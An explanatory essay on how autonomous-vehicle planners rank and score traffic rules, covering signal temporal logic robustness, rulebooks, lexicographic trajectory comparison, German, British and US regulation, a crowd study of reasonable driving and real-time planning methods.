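Take the rule "do not cross a solid line". Let $d(t)$ be the distance at time $t$ from the car's left edge to the line, positive while the car is on its own side and negative once it is over. If $\text{solid}(t)$ means that the line beside the car is solid, the rule becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\bigl(\text{solid}(t) \Rightarrow d(t) \ge 0\bigr)$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at all times". Where the line is dashed, the condition holds automatically.

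Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for formulas like this one, built from conditions on measured quantities. It also comes with a number called robustness, which is positive if the car meets the requirement with room to spare and negative if it misses. The usual version follows these rules:

| Formula | Meaning | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| $d \ge 0$ | The car is on its own side now | $d$ |
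| $\neg\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is false | Minus the robustness of $\varphi$ |
| $\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2$ | Both hold | The smaller of the two |
| $\varphi_1 \vee \varphi_2$ | At least one holds | The larger of the two |
| $\mathbf{G}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at all times | The smallest value over time |
| $\mathbf{F}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at some time | The largest value over time |

Suppose the line is solid throughout and the car's distances at five moments are 0.5, 0.1, −0.8, −0.8 and 0.3 metres. The robustness of $\mathbf{G}(d \ge 0)$ is −0.8, the worst of the five. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, convert robustness $\eta$ into a violation score with

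$$c = -\min(0, \eta)$$

which here gives 0.8. A car that stays 0.1 metres inside the line and one that stays half a metre inside both score zero, so the planner can't trade a lower objective for more margin than the rule requires.

Once the car has crossed, the usual robustness depends only on its greatest overhang. If the last distance were −0.8 instead of 0.3, the car would end the manoeuvre on the wrong side of the road, but its score would still be 0.8. Halder and colleagues give the example of two paths around a broken-down vehicle that have the same greatest overhang and so get the same score, although only one returns to the lane. One remedy is to add the rule $\mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{G}(d \ge 0)$, which requires the car to eventually get back into its lane and stay there.

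### Seconds, metres or the mere fact of a breach

Suppose the car can't wait and the gap inside its own lane is too narrow, so it can only choose between a slow pass and a fast pass. The slow pass goes 0.8 metres over the line for 6 seconds, and the fast pass 1.4 metres over for 3 seconds. The car ranks law first and safety second.

| What the score counts | Slow pass | Fast pass | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
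| The fact of a breach | 1 | 1 | Slow, because safety breaks the tie |
| Seconds over the line | 6 | 3 | Fast |
| Greatest overhang in metres | 0.8 | 1.4 | Slow |
| Metres times seconds | 4.8 | 4.2 | Fast |

The priority order is the same in every row, but the fast pass has a collision risk of 5 per million and the slow pass 2 per million. An engineer who chooses the unit is therefore also, probably unintentionally, choosing the level of risk.

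Halder and colleagues' own measure adds the overhang to $w$ times the fraction of the planning period that the breach lasts, where $w$ is a chosen weight. If the planning period is 10 seconds and the overhang stays constant, the slow pass scores $0.8 + 0.6w$ and the fast pass $1.4 + 0.3w$. The slow pass does better if $w$ is below 2, and the fast pass does better if $w$ is above 2. The priority order avoids weights between rules, but this measure needs a weight within a rule. This weight is easier to set than one between safety and delay, because it compares two aspects of the same offence.

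Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, discuss the same choice for a speed limit of 45 km/h. They argue that scoring only whether a car breaks the limit is of little use, because a car that has to break it then has no reason to break it by less. They suggest counting the time above the limit, or that time multiplied by the greatest excess. Counting time alone can reward speeding. A car that covers 100 metres at 50 km/h spends 7.2 seconds above the limit, while at 90 km/h it spends only 4. Multiplying by the excess gives scores of 36 and 180, so the slower car does better.

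Published rule sets measure violations in a mix of units. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021), a car that reaches at most 1 metre into the next lane can score 1 metre on lane keeping. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for driving systems, counts the time steps that the car spends outside its lane. For driving on the wrong side of the road, it adds up, over time, the area of the car that is on that side.

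The engineer also has to decide which part of the car a rule applies to. Chang and colleagues tried applying the rule about the correct side of the road to the car's centre instead of its whole outline. This changed which trajectory ranked higher in 69 of the pairs they compared. If the car in the table is 1.8 metres wide, its centre stays 0.1 metres inside the line during the slow pass, so the pass would break no rule if only the centre counted.

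### Rulebooks

Censi and colleagues developed the rulebook at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, to hold many such rules at once. A rule is any function $r$ that gives each possible outcome a violation score of zero or more, with zero meaning full compliance. An outcome includes the movements of the car and everyone else on the road. No outcome is forbidden outright, because the car must still choose the least bad option when every option is bad.

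The rulebook consists of these rules and a priority relation between them. One rule can rank above another, the two can have equal rank, or they can be incomparable, meaning that nobody has settled their relative priority. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if every respect in which $x$ is worse is outweighed by something more important:

$$x \lesssim y \iff \text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ some } r' \text{ ranked above } r \text{ has } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

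If the rules form a single ranked list, this is the familiar lexicographic order.

The graph below extends an example by Censi and colleagues in which a car comes up behind an obstacle. A collision rule is at the top. Higher rules take priority, and the two rules side by side are incomparable.

```
             No collision
                  |
        Get past the obstacle
            /           \
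   Solid line         Clearance
            \           /
             Short path
```

The clearance rule requires a minimum distance from the obstacle. The car has four paths, and the lengths are invented:

| Path | Collision | Blocked | Solid line | Too close | Length (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the obstacle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50 |
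| Cross the line | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 51 |
| Cross the line in a wide arc | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 53 |

Stopping is the worst option because it alone breaks the second-highest rule. The wide arc is worse than the ordinary crossing only because it is longer. That leaves squeezing past and the ordinary crossing. Squeezing past does worse on the clearance rule, the ordinary crossing does worse on the solid-line rule, and neither rule outranks the other. Squeezing past has a shorter path, but doing better on a lower rule can't make up for breaking a higher one.

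Two rules of equal rank would leave the same two paths. Unlike incomparable rules, rules of equal rank have the same relation to every other rule, so an engineer may merge them.

Censi and colleagues regard the choices a rulebook leaves open as useful freedom for whoever builds the planner. That is reasonable if the paths differ only in unimportant details. Here, however, two manufacturers could follow the same rulebook and one could produce a car that drives close to a stopped vehicle, from which somebody might step out, while the other produces a car that drives on the wrong side of the road.

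The collision column records only whether the planned path hits anything. If it recorded estimated collision risks instead, paths would hardly ever tie, so the other rules in the graph would rarely affect which path is chosen.

### Refining a rulebook for a country or a company

A country can start from a shared rulebook and settle the questions it leaves open. Censi and colleagues allow an engineer to add a priority between two rules, merge rules of equal rank into one score, or add a new rule below all the others. They prove that none of these changes reverses a strict preference of the original rulebook.

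The car squeezes past if a country ranks the solid line above clearance, and crosses the line if the country ranks clearance higher. Censi and colleagues found the same contrast when they ran both orders in the planner for nuTonomy's research car. The country could instead give the two rules equal rank and merge them, for instance by adding 1 point per second over the line to 10 points per metre of missing clearance. Merging is a weighted sum within one rank, and the country has to defend the weights.

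A company might then add a rule against driving through puddles. If it ranked the rule at the bottom of the graph, the rule could only break ties. If it ranked the rule above path length instead, and only the wide arc avoided a puddle, the car would prefer the wide arc to the ordinary crossing, which reverses a preference of the shared rulebook.

This restriction suits a company's comfort rules better than a country's laws. Suppose a country requires drivers to keep a lane free for emergency vehicles, and the shared rulebook has no such rule. To keep the guarantee, the country would have to rank the new duty below path length, which no legislator would accept. So either the shared rulebook needs a place for local legal duties from the start, or the country has to insert them higher up and recheck the whole rulebook.

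Splitting a rule in two can change a car's behaviour as much as changing the rule's rank. In a test by Censi and colleagues, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane. The car, travelling at 9.5 m/s, could not stop in time. With one rule for all collisions, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit the other vehicle at a lower speed. The researchers then separated collisions that would be the car's fault from collisions caused by others, and ranked the first kind higher. This time the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving against the traffic there, which protected the owner from liability but made the impact harder.

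Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in their production software, for a limited area of operation. They estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including one against scaring farm animals, in roughly a dozen ranked groups.

### Ranked classes and how to compare two trajectories

Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, removed incomparable rules altogether. In their version each rule belongs to a class, and the classes form a single ranking. Rules in the same class have equal priority. Every score lies between 0 and 1. To compare two trajectories:

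1. Find the highest class in which each trajectory breaks a rule. The trajectory whose highest breach is in the lower class is better.
2. If both classes are the same, take each trajectory's largest violation score in that class. The smaller one wins.
3. If those scores are equal too, go down to the next class and repeat.

In one of their examples, clearance from parked vehicles ranks highest, lane keeping and the speed limit share the next class, and comfort comes last. Trajectory *a* passes too close to a parked vehicle, while *b* and *c* don't, so *a* is the worst. In the second class, the largest violation score is 0.1 for *b* and 0.4 for *c*, so *b* is the best.

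The procedure almost always produces a winner, but it needs scores that are comparable across rules. If 0.1 stands for both 30 centimetres outside the lane and 5 km/h above the limit, somebody has decided that those two offences are equally serious, and that decision works like a weight. Taking the largest score also ignores the lower scores, so a trajectory that scores 0.40 on both lane keeping and speed beats one that scores 0.41 on lane keeping and 0 on speed. In a rulebook, those two trajectories would be incomparable.

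A complete ranking can still produce bad driving. Xiao and colleagues ranked lane keeping above minimum speed, and in one of their simulations the car stopped behind a parked vehicle and stayed there. This was optimal under the ranking because it broke only the lower-priority minimum-speed rule. The researchers considered this undesirable and proposed adding a rule to reach the goal, ranked above lane keeping. Halder and colleagues avoided the problem by ranking progress above lane keeping from the start, and their car passed.

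### Differences too small to matter

Trivial differences in violation scores can decide between plans, just as trivial differences in collision risk can, so Halder and colleagues group the scores into intervals. In their view, exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h or by 1 km/h may be practically the same, while exceeding it by 10 km/h is much more serious. If the first interval runs up to 1 km/h, the two smaller excesses tie and the plans are ranked by the next rule. Because the intervals are fixed, adding another plan can't change how two existing plans compare, which is an advantage over slack. The drawback is that nearly equal scores on either side of a boundary, such as 0.99 and 1.01 km/h, count as different.

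The scheme also gives zero violation its own interval, so a car that touches the line by a millimetre still ranks below one that doesn't. The car would break lower-ranked rules by any amount to avoid that millimetre. To prevent this, the designer would have to build a tolerance into the rule.

### Exceptions that duplicate the ranking

Many traffic rules include exceptions. German motorway law, as Maierhofer and colleagues formalise it, forbids driving faster than the traffic on the left, with three exceptions. One allows a driver to go slightly faster than a queue in the left lane. Such exceptions partly serve as a priority order, because they specify when a driver may put something else ahead of the rule.

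Leaving out an exception can be dangerous. Suppose the law lets drivers cross a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle, but the engineer's formula omits this. The car behind the broken-down vehicle can't wait, and it ranks law first and safety second. As before, it squeezes dangerously past inside its lane, this time to obey a prohibition that doesn't apply. If the formula includes the exception, all the ways past rank equally on the law, so the car chooses the slow pass because it is the safest. *SafeAuto* could cause this kind of mistake because its prompt instructs the language model to ignore actions that a rule only permits with the word "may".

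Another engineer might drop the exception and rank progress above the solid-line rule instead. The car would handle the broken-down vehicle properly, but it would also cross the line to overtake a slow tractor, which the law in this example doesn't allow. If the engineer includes both the exception and the ranking, time on the wrong side of the road isn't penalized during a lawful pass, so the legal rules give the car no incentive to return promptly.

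It is better to write the exception into the formula as narrowly as the law does and add a lower-ranked rule that counts time on the wrong side of the road. This takes work for every exception. Halder and colleagues think it is often impossible to list every conflict in advance, so they leave conflicts to the ranking.

### Duties that resist scoring

A duty to drive with reasonable care doesn't specify a distance, speed or time that an engineer can measure. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) encounters this problem in the junction rules of the British Highway Code. Rule 171 tells drivers to wait for "a safe gap in the traffic" before moving off. People know roughly what that means, but a car needs a figure in seconds or metres, and the right figure depends on speed, weather and what other drivers are likely to do.

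The usual solution is to replace the vague word with a list or a threshold. Maierhofer and colleagues do this for the rule against braking abruptly without a reason. They list three situations in which braking is acceptable, based on acceleration limits and the distance to the vehicle ahead, and treat any other braking as unnecessary. If a driver brakes hard because a load is coming loose on a lorry in the next lane, the formula classifies the braking as unnecessary, even though the driver has an excellent reason that a court could later accept.

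Legal status can't replace a safety ranking either. In the Highway Code, rules with the word MUST correspond to offences, while most of the others describe what a good driver does. Ranking every MUST above every piece of advice would put some rules in the wrong order for safety. For example, waiting for a safe gap is advice, but pulling out into too small a gap can be much more dangerous than many offences.

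These duties probably belong in the rulebook as several measurable rules, such as a minimum time to collision and a minimum distance from pedestrians, though a car can satisfy all of them and still drive carelessly.

### Many small breaches and one large one

Suppose a car passes ten parked vehicles, each 10 centimetres closer than it should. On another route, it passes only one vehicle too closely, by 50 centimetres. The first route is better if the score is the largest shortfall (0.1 metres against 0.5), but the second is better if the score is the sum (0.5 metres against 1). Chang and colleagues use the largest shortfall by default because it discourages a single extreme breach. Using the sum changed only 6 preferences in their comparison, so on ordinary trajectories this choice may matter less than which part of the car counts.

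Averages need more care. Xiao and colleagues' rule on clearance from pedestrians requires a distance that grows with the car's speed. For each pedestrian $i$, it takes the worst moment, divides the shortfall by the distance required at top speed and squares the result to get $\rho_i$. The total score for $n$ pedestrians is

$$P = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_i}$$

Suppose the car should keep 2 metres from pedestrians at its present speed and 3 metres at top speed, and it passes one pedestrian at half a metre. The shortfall is 1.5 metres, so $\rho$ is 0.25 and the total is 0.5. If nine other pedestrians are present and the car keeps well clear of them, the total falls to about 0.16, although the first pedestrian is in just as much danger. Passing all ten at about 1.5 metres, which most of them would hardly notice, would give the same total. For a rule meant to protect individuals,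 using the largest score is therefore safer than averaging.

Halder and colleagues similarly object to robustness measures that average over several requirements. One such measure combines a severe violation of −100 on one requirement and a narrow pass of 0.1 on another into a score of about −50, which makes the violation look half as bad as it is.

### Emergency vehicles

Chang and colleagues sort their 19 rules into groups, such as safety-critical rules, road compliance, progress and comfort, and let engineers reorder whole groups, because the rules allow more than $10^{35}$ possible orders, far too many to consider one by one. For an emergency vehicle, engineers may rank progress above road compliance, so that an ambulance on duty can temporarily drive against the traffic.

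In the worked case, suppose an ordinary car and an ambulance both rank safety first, with a slack of 1 per million on collision risk. Only waiting and passing slowly fall within that slack. The car ranks law second and allows no time over the solid line, so it waits. The ambulance ranks progress second, so it passes slowly. With a slack of 10 seconds on progress, the ambulance would drive on the wrong side of the road only if the lawful route took over 10 seconds longer.

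The engineer could instead exempt the ambulance from the road rules, but its violation score would then be zero wherever it drove, so it would have no reason under those rules to return to its own side. If the rules still apply but rank lower, the ambulance spends as little time on the wrong side as it can without losing more than the 10 seconds.

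## Who sets the order

Engineers can't rank a robot's rules entirely as they choose, because the law sets some of the priorities. Germany's Road Traffic Act includes several of them. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021), the provisions came into force on 28 July 2021 and allow vehicles such as shuttle buses and delivery vans to operate without a driver in approved areas.

### Germany: stop, then ask

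Most of the wording comes from the government's bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). Section 1e sets these requirements:

- The vehicle must be able to follow traffic rules by itself, and must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm.
- If some harm is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of what is at stake, and human life has the highest priority. If every option endangers somebody's life, the system may not weigh people by personal characteristics such as age or sex.
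- If the vehicle could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself into a minimal-risk state, which in practice means stopping somewhere safe.
- It then proposes manoeuvres to a human, the technical supervisor, and sends data about the situation. The supervisor decides whether to release a manoeuvre.
- If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse it and stay safe instead.

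The priority for human life applies only when some harm is unavoidable, although it resembles a strict safety-first order. It doesn't require a car to wait five minutes to lower its collision risk from 2 per million to 1 per million. In ordinary driving, the duty to stop matters more than this priority.

Both the slow pass and the fast pass around the broken-down vehicle cross a solid line, so the car has to stop and ask. Squeezing past inside the lane doesn't cross the line, so a planner given only the solid-line rule would treat it as lawful and do it, at a risk of 50 per million. The squeeze would probably breach the general duty in German traffic law not to endanger others, but an engineer would have to make that vague duty measurable before a planner could apply it.

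The German government's bill required the supervisor to clear a proposed manoeuvre as soon as the data allowed an assessment. In its *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021), the Bundestag's transport committee added that the supervisor must assess the manoeuvre and may clear it only if it doesn't endanger traffic safety.

That condition works like a fixed limit on risk, although the statute gives no number. If the supervisor tolerates 3 per million, only the slow pass qualifies.

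Without a release, the car behaves as if it ranked the law above progress. A release reverses those two priorities for a single manoeuvre, provided the risk is acceptable. If the supervisor answers within 40 seconds, the car loses 52 seconds in total by passing slowly, instead of 300 by waiting.

Stopping can also be the more dangerous choice. Suppose the broken-down vehicle is just past a blind bend, so that waiting behind it for 300 seconds carries a risk of 6 per million. A safety-first car would pass slowly at once, at a risk of 2 per million, but the statute as worded still requires it to stop and ask for approval. If the risk builds up evenly and the supervisor answers promptly, after 40 seconds, waiting adds 0.8 per million, for a total of 2.8. If nobody answers, the car waits the full 300 seconds, and the risk is 4 per million higher than if it had passed at once.

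The duty to stop covers breaches that would let the car continue its journey, but an emergency swerve across a line to avoid a child looks more like accident avoidance. This reading is only plausible, because Section 1e doesn't explicitly rank the two duties.

The government had defined the minimal-risk state by the safety of other road users and third parties. The committee also added the safety of the vehicle's occupants, and required the car to stop in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on.

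A stopped car can obstruct everyone behind it. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), by the German digital industry association Bitkom, discusses a requirement to remove vehicles in a minimal-risk state from the road immediately. Bitkom wants this requirement interpreted practically, in line with the rules for conventional vehicles.

### Who answers for the choice in Germany

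German law divides responsibility among several parties. The manufacturer must declare that the vehicle meets the requirements, and the Federal Motor Transport Authority grants the operating permit. The vehicle's registered keeper must make sure somebody carries out the supervisor's duties. The supervisor must be an individual because, according to the notes to the bill, an institution's internal organisation might interfere with the work. One person may supervise several vehicles.

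The supervisor is a weaker check than this suggests, because the car supplies both the proposals and much of the evidence. If the car's sensors underestimate the speed of an oncoming lorry, the supervisor may approve a dangerous pass because of the same error that led the car to propose it. The planner's priorities also affect which manoeuvres the supervisor sees.

The law requires the keeper to store the number and times of approvals, as well as data on accidents and near-accidents, and the authority can demand these records. If supervisors approved nearly every request within two seconds, the authority could see from the records that they were hardly assessing anything.

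### Britain: safely and legally

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the self-driving test only if it can travel autonomously safely and legally. The Act treats a vehicle as travelling legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. Safety and legality are therefore separate limits, and good performance on one cannot make up for failure on the other.

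In Britain, the broken-down vehicle may cause no conflict, because a narrow exception in the Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if they need to and the road is clear. A car that put legal compliance first could then pass slowly without the human supervisor's approval that German law requires.

Other conflicts remain. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a government consultation published on 17 June, proposes ten safety principles for deciding which vehicles to authorise. One is that vehicles should follow traffic laws and the Highway Code. Another is that they should minimise risk to their occupants and other road users, without disproportionately increasing the risk to any group. The rest cover matters such as vehicle control, hazards, weather and emergency services.

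The draft numbers the principles but does not rank them. If the only safe way past an obstacle is illegal, two principles conflict, and the minister has to decide whether the vehicle's response is acceptable. The standard of a careful and competent human driver gives some guidance, because such a driver might briefly cross a line to leave a cyclist more room. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported this standard and 39% opposed it.

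The government rejected a numerical safety target for now, mainly because British trials are too small to show with statistical confidence whether a vehicle meets one. Developers therefore have no official figure on which to base a risk limit or slack.

Some respondents to last year's call for evidence also wanted vehicles to make decisions transparently and on the basis of risk. The draft has no separate principle on this and leaves explainability to other parts of the regulatory system. The principles alone would not require a company to disclose how its cars rank safety, law and progress.

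The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The government expects the full regulatory framework by late 2027, according to the summary in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026).

### The United States: recalls and notices

US states write most traffic law, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicle defects and recalls. Much of the public evidence about how cars handle these conflicts comes from enforcement after the cars are on the road.

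In early 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars over a feature that let them roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour. The feature worked only on roads with low speed limits and when the car detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature, and disabled it with a software update.

This case shows a priority order unusually clearly because the rolling stop was a designed function with stated conditions. If the car classified the junction as clear, it could keep moving instead of making the legally required stop, as many human drivers do. NHTSA acted without waiting for a crash, objecting that entering a junction without stopping could increase the risk of one.

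Later cases are harder to interpret. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the company's driver-assistance system had run red lights or entered oncoming lanes. In December, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 robotaxis because the cars could drive past stopped school buses.

Neither set of incidents shows how the software ranked the rules. A car may rank stopping for a school bus above everything except avoiding collisions, and still drive past one because it fails to recognise the bus's signals. Changing the order of the rules would not fix that. Investigators would need the car's internal records to tell a ranking error from a perception error.

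Under a California law that took effect in July 2026, police can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The law fills a gap in enforcement, since an officer who stops an empty car has no driver to ticket.

The notices could also affect how companies rank the rules. Crossing a line to avoid a cyclist looks like the same breach as crossing it to save time. If officers issued notices for both, a company could receive fewer notices by programming its cars not to cross the line even when crossing would be safer. To avoid rewarding this, officers and regulators would need to consider why a car broke a rule.

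### What people consider reasonable

Legislation gives only part of an order, so researchers have also asked the public. For *The Reasonable Crowd*, a study at the self-driving car company Motional, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) made 576 videos of a simulated car travelling through 92 traffic situations. They showed participants two videos of the same situation at a time and asked them to choose the more reasonable driving.

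Sixty-five people made 40,560 judgements comparing 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair. The researchers recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants needed more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America and had to pass a test of easy comparisons.

Experts wrote 14 rules and arranged them in a rulebook before seeing any of the judgements. Avoiding collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users came first, followed by avoiding collisions with vehicles and staying on the road. Lower rules covered clearance, driving on the correct side, the speed limit and lane keeping. The car broke an average of four rules per video and none in only about 4% of videos, so most comparisons involved some compromise.

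The researchers combined all the judgements into a score for each video, and treated the higher-scoring video in each pair as the crowd's choice. The rulebook left 118 pairs undecided, mostly because it did not rank clearance on the left against clearance on the right. It matched the crowd on 78.9% of the others. To cover every pair, the researchers added a small decision tree, trained on the judgements, for the undecided cases. They then compared the result with models that had learned entirely from the data:

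| Model | All pairs | Pairs with least agreement | Pairs with most agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rulebook with decision tree | 78.4% | 57.4% | 86.8% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% | 54.3% | 90.4% |
| Decision tree alone | 76.4% | 56.5% | 86.4% |
| Random forest | 82.3% | 60.9% | 93.3% |

Logistic regression here is a weighted sum of the differences in violation scores, so its result is directly relevant to the choice between ranking and weighting. The results for the experts' ranking and the weighted sum differ by less than one percentage point, which is within the reported variation of about 2.5 to 3 points. The weighted sum had the advantage of learning from crowd data, while the experts set their order without it.

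The typical participant agreed with the crowd's choice 84.1% of the time, so no model could be expected to come close to 100%. Unsurprisingly, all the models did only slightly better than chance on the pairs with the least agreement, where neither option got more than 60% of the vote.

Average accuracy can also hide serious mistakes. In one pair, the car hit a pedestrian in one video and a vehicle in the other. The rulebook ranked hitting the vehicle as better, as did 29 of 34 participants, but both logistic regression and the random forest ranked hitting the pedestrian as better. About 14% of the pairs already contained collisions, so the models had many examples to learn from. Helou and colleagues suggest that training could give such pairs more weight, but the rulebook guarantees the pedestrian's priority without any training.

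Strict priority matched participants' preferences less well for rules lower in the order. In one video, the car passed much too close to a vehicle on its right. In the other, it went slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook ranks staying on the correct side above clearance, so the close pass ranked higher. All 14 participants preferred the other video, choosing a small breach of a higher rule over a large breach of a lower one. The choice resembles the one between squeezing past the broken-down vehicle and crossing the line. The researchers suggest ignoring breaches of a higher rule that fall below a threshold learned from data.

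Some disagreements came from the rules themselves, and reordering the rules would not have fixed them. In one pair, the car changed lanes to keep its distance from a pedestrian beside the road, and none of the 14 participants preferred this. The required distance was probably too large. In another pair, 33 of 34 participants preferred the car that broke the clearance rule for pedestrians on the road by a larger margin, because the other car was driving much faster. This suggests that the required distance should increase more steeply with speed.

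The study cannot establish how strictly cars should obey the law. Its simulated roads had no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, the weather was always sunny, and the other road users never reacted to the car. Participants sometimes could not tell from the videos whether a collision had happened. They also judged what looked reasonable, which may differ from what is lawful or statistically safe.

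### Obeying the law and breaking it for safety

Other people rely on cars to follow the rules. The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's state governments, said in its opinion on the 2021 bill (published by the Bundestag) that all road users may trust autonomous vehicles to obey the rules of conduct, though it noted that emergency services have exemptions. Where there is a solid line, an oncoming driver may go faster or leave less room because nobody should cross it. If driverless cars crossed often, drivers would have to allow for it, and risk estimates based on today's roads might no longer hold.

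Compliance is also easier to check than estimated risk. A police officer can see a car cross a line but cannot see that its software estimated the risk at 2 per million. If a company could justify any breach with its own estimate, regulators would have to audit the estimate each time. The company would have an incentive to judge the breach safe, since quicker journeys please its customers.

Errors matter too, because the same software repeats them across a fleet. Imagine that whenever a car judges a breach to be safer, it is right 95% of the time and lowers the risk by 1 per million. In the other 5% of cases, it has missed something and raises the risk by 30 per million. The average effect is then

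$$0.95 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 30 = -0.55$$

so letting the car break the rule makes matters worse by 0.55 per million, even though it is nearly always right.

Strict compliance can still be far more dangerous than a breach. If the car behind the broken-down vehicle cannot wait, it can obey the line only by squeezing past, at a risk of 50 per million, compared with 2 per million if it crosses. Crossing therefore lowers the risk by 48 per million when the car is right. If errors are as frequent as before and each adds as much risk, the average reduction is still about 44 per million. The possibility of error is a good reason to refuse breaches with tiny expected benefits, but the benefit here is large enough to make it a poor one.

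Human drivers already have some freedom to break traffic rules for safety. If they cross a line to avoid a child, a sensible police officer won't penalize them. Too much caution may also create risk, as one respondent to the British call for evidence warned that people might drive more aggressively around vehicles that seemed too cautious.

It is probably better to let a car break a traffic rule on its own judgement only if doing so lowers the risk by a clear margin. That would rule out a rolling stop, which saves time or makes the ride smoother but is no safer than a full stop. It would usually allow an emergency swerve. If breaking the rule would merely let the car continue, the German procedure of stopping and asking for permission is reasonable, as long as stopping is safe and someone responds.

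A strict order has no such margin, but slack can supply one. If a designer ranked safety first and the law second, and gave safety a slack equal to the margin, the car would break a traffic rule only when every lawful plan was riskier than the safest plan by more than that slack.

### Why developers should not choose alone

Somebody has to choose the size of a margin. Developers know what their sensors can detect and how often their predictions fail, so they have to take part. But they also profit from faster service, while other road users bear much of the risk and can hardly notice a threshold deep in the software.

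The Motional experts were careful, but the crowd still disagreed with some of their thresholds. This shows that expertise alone does not settle what counts as reasonable, though it does not prove the experts wrong, since a majority can be mistaken about danger. Helou and colleagues say they did not intend their rulebook as the correct specification of driving.

If the public sets the order, a crowd of mostly drivers might accept closer passes than cyclists would. The British draft principle against a disproportionate increase in risk to any group would help protect minorities from such preferences. The public also cannot vote on every pair of rules. A set of 14 rules contains 91 pairs, and the roughly 200 rules that Censi and colleagues expected a full rulebook to need would contain 19,900.

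Legislators can realistically settle the order of only a few of these pairs, such as whether obeying the law comes before saving time. A regulator could consult the people who bear the risk, then set and publish the risk limits and safety margins. Developers could then order the rules on comfort and efficiency themselves, as long as their choices kept the car within those limits.

To check the result, a regulator could give every company the same conflicts and ask what its cars would do. For the broken-down vehicle, the company would have to state how long the car would wait, what collision risk it would accept to cross the line, and whether it would ask a human first. The regulator could test the answers in simulation and compare them with stored data from the road, without publishing the company's code.

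## Computing ranked motion plans in real time

Before a moving car can use a ranking to compare trajectories, it has to find trajectories worth comparing. Its steering and acceleration vary continuously, so it has infinitely many to choose from. Planners usually use model predictive control (MPC), in which the car plans the next few seconds, carries out the first fraction of a second, and plans again from its new position. If it replans ten times a second, it has 100 milliseconds for each plan.

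A short planning horizon also limits what the ranking can take into account. A planner that looks 3 seconds ahead can't predict that waiting behind the broken-down vehicle will take 300 seconds, so engineers replace delay with something the planner can measure within the horizon. Halder and colleagues, for example, check how far the car is from its scheduled position at the end of the 3 seconds.

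### One objective at a time

The most direct method is sequential. As with a slack budget for a whole trip, the planner solves a series of constrained problems, but it allows no slack on the earlier results. If $c_i(y)$ is the violation score of trajectory $y$ on rule $i$, the planner solves

$$\min_{y}\ c_i(y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_j(y) = c_j^{*} \ \text{ for all } j < i$$

for each rule in turn, considering only trajectories that the car can physically drive. Here $c_j^{*}$ is the best value found for rule $j$.

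This takes one optimisation per priority level, and often one more at the end for general performance. With 12 rules and 100 milliseconds, each optimisation gets about 8 milliseconds. The later ones are also harder because each has one more constraint than the one before.

With 12 rules, Halder and colleagues' version of the sequential method took 4.9 seconds per plan on average, or about 0.41 seconds per rule. The same solver took 0.38 seconds per plan when it minimised a single combined score, so each priority level took about as long as an entire single-score plan.

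The sequential method also found no plan in 51.3% of the scenarios. Its solver tries random trajectories, and at each stage it had to discard any that did not match the results of earlier stages. A sequential planner with a solver designed to handle constraints might fail less often.

Robot arms and humanoids use the same idea at the level of their joints, where engineers call it hierarchical quadratic programming. A quadratic program minimises a quadratic function, such as a sum of squared errors, under linear constraints. A humanoid might rank keeping its balance first, moving its hand to a target second and holding a comfortable posture third. If $x$ lists the joint accelerations and task $i$ requires $A_i x = b_i$, the first program finds the $x_1^{*}$ that minimises $\lVert A_1 x - b_1 \rVert^2$. The second is

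$$\min_{x}\ \lVert A_2 x - b_2 \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad A_1 x = A_1 x_1^{*}$$

Fixing the position and orientation of a hand uses six degrees of freedom. An arm with seven joints has one left, so it can move its elbow away from a shelf while the hand stays still.

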